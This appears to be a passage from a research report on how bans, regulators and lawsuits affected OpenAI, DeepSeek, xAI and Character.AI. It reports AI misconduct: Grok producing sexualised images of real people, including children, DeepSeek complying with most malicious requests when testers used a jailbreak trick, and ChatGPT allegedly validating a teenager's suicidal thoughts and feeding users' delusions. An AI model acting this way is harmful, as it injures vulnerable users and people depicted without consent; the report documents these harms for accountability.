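Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the block and four after. This time they found no significant effect on output overall, but Italian programmers became less likely to close an *issue* (mark a reported problem as solved). The daily chance fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

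Less experienced programmers, identified by their newer accounts, became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of recording any output was roughly 10% higher in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect on output then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were less able to spot, though it may also have distracted them. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports this newer result rather than the 50% fall.

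Even the larger study covers only a few days, and programmers could still use alternatives such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology. Many people also got around the block. In Italy, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped, and so did use of Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT. Because of these workarounds, OpenAI probably lost fewer users than the block covered.

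The other study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), looked at share prices. It estimated each company's exposure to ChatGPT from how many of its workers' tasks ChatGPT could perform or assist, and matched Italian companies with others in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. During the block, shares in Italian companies with high exposure did about 9% worse than shares in those with low exposure, after allowing for the gap between high- and low-exposure companies elsewhere in Europe. The effect was largest for smaller and newer companies.

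A 9% loss seems very large for a four-week block of a chatbot that was only four months old. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors had become worried about how Italy would regulate AI in the longer term. If so, the fall reflects fear of future rules as well as the loss of access to ChatGPT. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

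The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), focuses on financial analysts, and the 9% result does not appear in its abstract. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts following the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

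### What it cost OpenAI

OpenAI lost very little in sales. The Garante put ChatGPT's monthly users in Italy at 1.8 million in March 2023, and OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly users worldwide that November. If Italy accounted for 2% of OpenAI's revenue, a guess based on those figures, four weeks of Italian sales would have been worth about $1.6 million at the average rate for 2023, or a little over half a day of the company's total revenue. The true figure may well be lower, because the block came in April and OpenAI's sales grew during the year.

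OpenAI lost market access in one country, but the order delayed development little, if at all. There is no public evidence that it delayed a model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, before the leak, and the conditions allowed it to continue training. Senior managers spent some time on the dispute, but the people who wrote privacy notices and built age checks mostly did not train models.

Data protection law can affect training more directly than it did in Italy's case. In June 2024, Meta agreed with the Irish authority to pause its plans to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It began that training in May 2025, with better notices and an easier way to object. But the pause didn't prevent Meta from training models on other data.

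No other EU country followed Italy in blocking ChatGPT. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force in April 2023, but its report a year later contained only preliminary views. Bertomeu and colleagues note that Google's rival chatbot, Bard, didn't reach the EU until 13 July 2023. If the scrutiny of OpenAI made Google more cautious, it helped keep a competitor out of the whole EU for 11 weeks after ChatGPT returned to Italy. The dates alone can't show that the scrutiny had this effect, but they make it hard to argue that the block left OpenAI behind Google in Europe.

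The order changed how OpenAI treated its users, both in Italy and elsewhere. The company offered people across the EU its new form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and gave some of the additional information to people outside Europe, as the Garante acknowledged in a statement quoted by Blitz Quotidiano. Only Italy got the full age-verification system. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI would not have made any of these changes, or moved to set up in Europe, voluntarily. The opt-out form and the draft legal assessment of February 2023 suggest that OpenAI would have done part of the work anyway, though the order clearly made it finish sooner.

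Whether OpenAI gained time by launching first depends on how long compliance would have taken beforehand. The first legal draft took about six weeks, and meeting the seven conditions took another two and a half weeks. If OpenAI had done both before opening ChatGPT to Italians, and had done nothing else in parallel, it would have launched there almost nine weeks later. Instead, ChatGPT was available in Italy for four months and then unavailable for four weeks. The lost weeks may have been worth more than the early ones, because ChatGPT had many more users by April than in December. But OpenAI could have launched everywhere else first and in Italy later, so even full compliance need not have delayed its next model.

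## What did national bans cost DeepSeek and xAI?

Italy's block kept OpenAI out of one country for four weeks. DeepSeek and xAI each faced action from several governments at about the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that nearly matched the best American models in mathematics and programming. xAI makes Grok, a chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Governments restricted DeepSeek mainly because of where it sent people's data, and Grok because it made sexualised images of real people on request.

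### The restrictions on DeepSeek

| Place | Date in 2025 | Restriction | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Order to stop processing Italians' data | Model weights, and at first the website and installed apps |
| Taiwan | 3 February | Ban on use by government bodies | All private use |
| Australia | 4 February | Ban on federal government devices | All private use |
| South Korea | 15 February to 28 April | Halt to new app downloads | Website, installed apps, model weights |
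| Germany | 27 June | Request that Apple and Google review the app for removal | Everything, unless the two companies agreed |

DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so no order against its app could withdraw the model itself. Microsoft was offering R1 on its cloud service by 29 January, nine days after the release.

Italy acted first. On 28 January its regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and issued its order on 30 January.

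Unlike OpenAI in 2023, DeepSeek disputed that it had to answer to Italian regulators at all, so the length of its Italian ban was partly its own choice. The ban also did not fully block access. Italy's competition authority later investigated whether DeepSeek warned Italian users clearly enough about false answers, and closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. The authority would have had little reason to seek those warnings if Italians could no longer reach the service.

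The bans on government devices were more common but narrower. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek, Texas barred it from state devices on 31 January, and the Czech Republic barred it from public administration in July. DeepSeek lost some civil servants as users because of these rules. Such bans could matter more to a company that sells to governments, but DeepSeek had little prospect of doing that in those countries.

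South Korea's suspension most resembled a penalty for a specific failing. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. The data included users' prompts, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek admitted it had partly neglected Korean law and agreed to withdraw its app from app stores while it fixed the problems.

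To bring its app back, DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean, let users keep their prompts out of training, added an age check, and stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance affiliate. The commission also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent. The app returned after 72 days. As with OpenAI in Italy, DeepSeek did not have to alter a model.

DeepSeek probably benefited from launching in South Korea before it complied. If it had taken the same ten weeks to comply first, it would have missed the weeks after R1's release, when curiosity peaked. Instead it had about 1.2 million weekly users there in late January, second only to ChatGPT, according to the analytics company WiseApp.

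### Usage, chips and later models

Korean interest was already falling when the suspension began. IGAWorks, another analytics company, estimated that DeepSeek had about 190,000 daily users in South Korea on 28 January and 75,000 on 4 February, 11 days before new downloads stopped. Several ministries blocked the app on their computers that week, but most of the drop came before they did. Comparing January with March would therefore overstate the suspension's effect by including this earlier decline, which had other causes.

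The research company SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025 that worldwide traffic to DeepSeek's own website had fallen since February while its competitors' traffic grew. Over the same period, use of DeepSeek's models on other companies' servers had risen almost twentyfold. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek was short of computing power and kept most of its chips for research, so its own service was slow and customers went elsewhere.

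On 6 February 2025, DeepSeek stopped letting software developers add credit to their accounts because it did not have enough servers, and it did not resume until 25 February. The Korean suspension started in the middle of this period. When a company is this short of servers, losing some foreign users of a free app frees a little computing power and might speed up research slightly.

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia, but a very small share in North America and most of Europe. The bans may have contributed to this difference, but DeepSeek also faces less competition in China and Russia because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there.

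The bans did not visibly affect DeepSeek's releases. DeepSeek published an improved version of its V3 model on 24 March 2025, while the Korean suspension was in force. An update to R1 followed on 28 May, V3.1 on 21 August and V3.2 on 1 December.

Limited access to chips did hurt DeepSeek. American export controls bar Chinese companies from buying the most powerful AI chips, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that this was a bigger problem for him than money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next major model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and had gone back to chips from the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 says the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power, and neither this report nor the Financial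 Times account mentions privacy regulators.

### Did the bans punish carelessness?

DeepSeek was careless with data. Besides making the transfers the Korean commission found, it left a database open to anyone on the internet, which the security company Wiz discovered in January 2025. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. Italy and South Korea also treated DeepSeek much as Italy had treated OpenAI, an American company, which suggests that they objected mostly to DeepSeek's conduct.

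A company's nationality matters far more in the bans that keep DeepSeek off government devices. Taiwan already barred its public bodies from using Chinese technology, and its officials warned that data could reach China. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called his government's approach "country-agnostic", but the risk he described came from what a foreign government might do with the data.

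DeepSeek's trouble in Germany came partly from China's laws and partly from its own choices. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected that DeepSeek sent Germans' data to China without showing that it would be protected to a standard equivalent to the EU's. European law requires this of every company, including American ones, but it is much harder to show for China, because the authorities there have wide powers to obtain data from companies. DeepSeek might have met the objection by keeping Europeans' data in Europe. In May, Kamp asked it to comply or withdraw the app voluntarily, and when it did neither, she turned to Apple and Google.

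None of these restrictions was a response to DeepSeek's weak safety testing or weak safeguards against misuse, although there was evidence of both. Researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 in January 2025, and it refused none of them. In September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American companies doing well, but the gap is very large.

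### How many images Grok made

In December 2025, X gave all its users a tool for generating and editing images with Grok. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Grok often posted the result publicly, and some of the people undressed were children.

The best-known estimate, from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok posted about three million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December (LexisNexis (2026)). The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, judged about 65% of the sample to be photorealistic and sexualised, and applied that share to the total.

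In the sample, 101 images appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is a central estimate and the group counted images of children in revealing clothing, not all of which would be illegal.

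Other counts gave lower shares. The New York Times estimated conservatively that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million in nine days, sexualised women. AI Forensics, a European research group, found that 53% of about 20,000 images from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. The estimates differ partly because each group defined "sexualised" differently. The Center for Countering Digital Hate didn't examine the prompts, so its total includes images of invented people and perhaps of some users who edited photos of themselves. Even a small fraction of the lowest estimate would be a very large number of victims.

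### Which corner did xAI cut?

Vergnolle cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. She also read the three annual risk reports that X had filed under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that makes the largest platforms identify and reduce the dangers of their services. X did not assess Grok in any of the reports, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a low risk.

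Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 over sexualised images that they say resulted from a deliberate choice. Virginia alleges that most major developers build their products so that they can't produce such images, but that xAI removed these safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract more users to a "lagging product" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company replied that such content is abhorrent and that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

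If Virginia is right, cutting this corner saved xAI little development time. The company announced limits on image editing for all users within three weeks of the surge, so adding basic limits before launch could hardly have caused a longer delay than that. xAI did gain attention. The Washington Post reported figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower showing that downloads of the Grok app rose sharply in January. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

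### The blocks in Southeast Asia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines around 15 January. All three restored access after the company promised better safeguards. The Philippines did so after about a week, Malaysia after 12 days, and Indonesia after about three weeks, on condition that the company kept its promises.

The bans caused small losses of market access. If 5% of Grok's users lived in Indonesia, which is a guess, losing them for 22 days would equal losing about one day of Grok's worldwide use. The true loss was smaller because the countries blocked Grok's website and app but left X open, and users could get around the block with a VPN.

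The three governments intervened within about two weeks of the surge, while xAI was deciding what to change. British, European and American authorities were also making threats that week, so it is impossible to say how much of the change the blocks caused.

### Did xAI's changes work?

X made its first change on 9 January, limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Users could still reach similar tools elsewhere, including on Grok's own website (Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* (2026)). Virginia argues that the limit only made the images profitable. On 14 January the company announced restrictions on image editing for all users (Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026)).

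Nine Reuters reporters then tested the restrictions with fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In many of those prompts, the reporters had told Grok that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. Two weeks later, it produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), though the drop might be partly chance because the test was small. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kind of request.

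The fixes were enough to end the blocks in Asia, but they didn't solve the problem. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that Grok's standalone app and website kept making sexualised images of people without their consent after X announced its changes.

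### Eleven months without a penalty

The large regulators started almost as quickly as Indonesia, but by early December 2026, none of the three that got the most attention had fined the company over the images.

| Authority | Opened its case | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | 12 January | Still gathering evidence, with no provisional finding |
| California's attorney general | Mid-January | No lawsuit or fine announced |
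| European Commission | 26 January | No decision |

Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But on 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so it could investigate only X. The case therefore excluded the standalone Grok app, where Virginia says the problem continued.

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers audited how X and Grok behaved and found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X, a problem the company quickly fixed. On 14 October the regulator dropped its questions about children's access and kept those about illegal content (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)). If Ofcom decides that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision, so a final decision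 in 2026 was very unlikely.

Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but this is much harder than what Indonesia did. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director for online safety, explained why in a letter to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom can start the process only while a company is still breaking the rules. Even a temporary order needs almost as much evidence as a permanent one, and because a court has to decide, the process isn't "particularly speedy". A company can therefore weaken the case for a block by making partial fixes whenever pressure rises, without solving the whole problem. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might let Ofcom order urgent measures itself.

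The European Commission opened its case to find out whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle reported on 3 December that the investigation was still running. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that same week.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, after a two-year investigation. People sometimes connect the fine with the scandal, but it came before the images spread and concerned other matters, including the blue check marks that X sells to users. X is contesting the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support the company in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Vergnolle describes strong American pressure on the EU to enforce the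 DSA less. A developer is less likely to pay foreign penalties if its home government will fight them.

**California** was still in talks with xAI a month after its January demand. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped, but said stopping would not excuse what the company had already done. He said xAI had deflected responsibility and still allowed paying subscribers to make some sexualised content (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

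Other governments went further than California, but slowly. Canada's privacy watchdog concluded in June that Grok had broken privacy law (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). Baltimore sued in March, more than two months after the surge. Virginia and Oregon did not act until late November, and New Mexico sued on 1 December, naming Musk personally. New Mexico's complaint alleges that Grok made dozens of sexual images of adults and children in the state, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026).

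Virginia is asking the court for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, the surrender of profits, and an order against further violations. At $2,500 each, it would take 400,000 violations to reach a $1 billion penalty. The order might force xAI to change Grok's image tool, but the state isn't asking the court to stop the company from training models.

One regulator did affect training, over a different matter. In November 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had stopped (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026)). X lost that source of data but could continue to train on the rest.

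### What xAI did in the same months

xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. That was in the middle of the scandal, but investors had probably agreed most of the terms earlier. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its case, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the military would start using Grok on its networks. His department can't have been unaware of the images, which were in the news worldwide.

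SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. But the deal gave xAI a much richer parent company, and a worse scandal would have made the purchase harder to justify to SpaceX's other shareholders. xAI released a new version of its image and video generator that same week, and a test version of its next language model, Grok 4.20, in mid-February.

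There is no public sign that the scandal delayed any of this. The staff who wrote new filters and answered regulators may have lost some weeks, but the safety team had only two or three people, so little of that time can have come from model training. If xAI's development was barely delayed, it also lost almost no time relative to its rivals, because none of them gained time from the affair.

xAI did trail the leading developers, though none of the regulators or states suing it has attributed this to the backlash. Musk's own explanation, in March 2026, was that he had not built xAI right the first time and had to rebuild it from the foundations. Many of its founders had left by then. Virginia puts the cause and effect the other way round: xAI was already behind, and removed the safeguards to catch up. That is an allegation in a lawsuit, but such a gamble would make sense for a company that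 was behind.

That gamble may eventually cost more because xAI joined SpaceX. The states' lawsuits name SpaceX as a defendant, along with the AI subsidiary it has since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. If a court holds SpaceX liable, the victims and the states can collect from a company with far more money than xAI had when Grok made the images.

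## What have lawsuits and investigations over chatbot harms cost the companies?

Indonesia blocked Grok within two weeks of the surge in sexualised images. Families who say a chatbot contributed to a relative's death have had to rely mostly on the courts, which are much slower. By early December 2026, no verdict had been reported in any of their cases. The two companies they sue most often are Character Technologies and OpenAI. Character Technologies, the start-up behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI, settled its first cases in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy in October. OpenAI faces far more lawsuits but has kept releasing models.

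### How the law applies to a chatbot

Families usually make several claims at once. To win a *negligence* claim, they must show that the company owed the user a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and so caused the harm. Skipped tests and ignored warnings are direct evidence of carelessness. *Strict product liability* doesn't require proof of carelessness, so in principle a developer that took great care could still lose. The family must show that the product was defectively designed or lacked an adequate warning, and that this caused the harm.

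*Wrongful death* laws let relatives sue for their losses from a death, but the relatives must prove an underlying wrong, such as negligence. *Consumer protection* laws ban unfair or deceptive business practices. A state attorney general can generally enforce them by showing that a company misled the public about its product's safety, without tying the company to a particular death.

The companies have several defences. One is that a chatbot's output is not a product. Courts developed strict liability for physical goods and have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991, for example, a US appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for an encyclopedia of mushrooms after two readers relied on it and became severely ill. Another defence is that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's words and the user's right to receive them. Companies can also cite Section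 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the company's own system writes the replies.

Causation is often the hardest thing for families to prove. Suicide usually has many causes, and courts have often treated it as an independent act for which nobody else is liable. The problem is similar when a user harms other people. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

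### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit against the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had previously worked.

According to the complaint, Character.AI's founders had built a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it partly because of safety concerns, and they left to develop the technology faster. Garcia alleged that Character.AI then offered its product to children without properly checking ages, warning parents of the dangers, or directing a child who spoke of suicide towards help. She also said the company had designed its characters to seem human so users would become attached to them.

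Character.AI denied liability and said it took users' safety seriously. Google said it had no role in designing or running the app. In the week of the lawsuit, Character.AI announced new protections, including a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when they mention self-harm. Since the company could add the pop-up so quickly, including it at launch would have caused little delay.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Garcia should lose even if all her allegations were true. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and kept Google in the case, a decision that AI News' *Character AI weighs sale or new funding amid legal and cost pressures* also describes. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than about the ideas expressed in the chats. She also declined to hold, at that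 stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

The ruling exposed the companies to a trial, but it didn't decide whether the allegations were true, and it doesn't bind the California courts hearing most of the cases against OpenAI. No higher court reviewed it. In January 2026, nearly two years after Sewell's death, the defendants agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and four related ones on confidential terms, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

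### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They say that Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork but came to confide in it, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

Adam's family alleges in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. They also allege that OpenAI shortened the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had twice weakened its models' instructions on self-harm in the year before he died. Proving that OpenAI did this knowingly would strengthen their case for punitive damages, which punish a defendant and can far exceed the loss.

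OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied causing it. It said Adam had shown signs of suicidal thinking long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards and using it without a parent's consent. The family replied that OpenAI was blaming a child for using the product as designed.

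Besides damages, the Raines want a court order requiring OpenAI to check users' ages, offer parental controls and automatically end some conversations about self-harm. Such an order would change ChatGPT but wouldn't stop OpenAI from training new models.

The case has moved slowly. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with other claims against OpenAI so that one court could handle the preparation for trial. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases in the group, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and added that they would be paused until a trial judge took over. The latest reported step came in August, almost a year after the Raines sued, when the new judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves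 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

### How many lawsuits followed?

Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI failed to halt the federal case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so it has to defend itself in two courts over the same deaths.

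In June 2026, another mother sued over her daughter's suicide (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a plan to reduce the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four cases on 14 October, after already filing a dozen (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

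By early December 2026, individuals and families had brought at least 21 suits, and probably more, against OpenAI over physical or psychological harm. The 21 are the 12 cases in the original coordinated group, the four from 14 October and five others that are clearly separate. They don't include a proposed class action over children's data or any suits by states.

Character.AI has faced at least six lawsuits over chatbot harms. Three families sued on one day in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York (Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). Those three cases, Garcia's and one from Texas appear to be the five that the companies settled. After the settlements, another plaintiff sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in August 2026 (Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit*).

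One plaintiff did get a court order quickly. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. The following week a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). This order was far easier to grant than one to stop training a model, because the danger was immediate and the order affected a single account that OpenAI had already suspended.

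### What have governments done?

On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children before and after release, made money from users' engagement, and enforced age limits. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Lawyers and safety staff have to spend time on the answers, but the orders did not restrict any product, and the FTC has not publicly announced a penalty as a result.

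Illinois and several other states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, and found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, alleging that it designed characters to entice children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing. The Kentucky Attorney General points out that some of the characters were based on programmes for small children, such as *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*.

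The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 mainly accuse it of making false claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and say it rushed from one model to the next without enough testing. Many of the claims resemble those Meta settled with states two months earlier over teenagers' use of social media, so the attorneys general have a recent example of a large technology company choosing to settle.

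| Government action | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC orders, September 2025 | Seven companies | No announced penalty |
| Kentucky's lawsuit, January 2026 | Character.AI | No reported judgment |
| Florida's lawsuit, June 2026 | OpenAI | No reported ruling on its request for an injunction |
| Eight states' lawsuits, October 2026 | OpenAI | At an early stage |
| Objections by 42 attorneys general, November 2026 | Sale of Character.AI | Court hearing due on 7 and 8 December |

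California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI without suing. In 2025 the company wanted to convert its commercial arm into a more conventional corporation, and it needed the two states' attorneys general not to object. In September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. The following month they let the conversion go ahead after OpenAI promised, among other things, that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could stop the release of a model. Attorneys general are unlikely to have this kind of influence often, because it depended on OpenAI wanting something from them.

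### What did the companies change?

Character.AI made the largest change. On 29 October 2025 it said it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to the lawsuits and to pressure from regulators. The ban was due to take full effect by 25 November, with daily time limits until then (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025)). Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). But the states argued that children could get around the restrictions and that a future owner could drop them.

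Character.AI probably lost few users to the ban. When it announced the change, it had about 20 million monthly users and said that fewer than 10% had registered as under 18, though some children had surely registered as adults. In an October 2026 court filing, the states still put the total at more than 20 million (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)), which suggests that the number of users did not collapse, though the states may have used an older figure. If minors had brought in a tenth of the company's revenue in its best month, losing them all would have cost it about $500,000 a month.

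**OpenAI** restricted much less. It announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and launched them on 29 September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting users' ages from their behaviour and applying stricter settings to those who seem to be under 18.

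These changes did not visibly slow ChatGPT's growth. It had about 700 million weekly users when the Raines sued, 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million by February 2026. Growth might have been faster without the restrictions, but teenagers can still use ChatGPT under stricter settings, whereas Character.AI shuts them out of its main feature.

### Did a lawsuit delay a model?

There is no public evidence that a lawsuit or investigation has delayed the release of a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, six days after plaintiffs filed seven new lawsuits against it, and GPT-5.2 a month later. Competition seems to have affected that schedule more than litigation did. At the beginning of December, after Google had released a strong new model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to set other projects aside and focus on improving ChatGPT.

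As part of its response, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and on 3 October 2025 it released a version of its default model trained to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Despite the scale of the problem, the new version came out less than six weeks after the Raines sued, though OpenAI had begun some of the work before then.

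The pressure did delay OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The feature was due in December 2025, but OpenAI postponed it into 2026, at first because it wanted its age prediction to work better. In February 2026 it also withdrew GPT-4o, the model central to many of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT. OpenAI said that by then only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and newer models had replaced it.

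Litigation takes up staff time, but neither company has published how much. Engineers may have to find old records, explain design decisions and testify. Nine separate state lawsuits will add to this burden. Coordinating the California cases should reduce it for OpenAI, since Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the aim is to streamline pretrial work.

**Character.AI** had stopped trying to be a frontier developer before it was first sued, so the lawsuits can't have caused it to stop. In August 2024 Google hired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers, and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI said it would rely more on other developers' models from then on. Garcia filed the first lawsuit two months later.

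### Why did Character.AI go bankrupt?

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Character Technologies' chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

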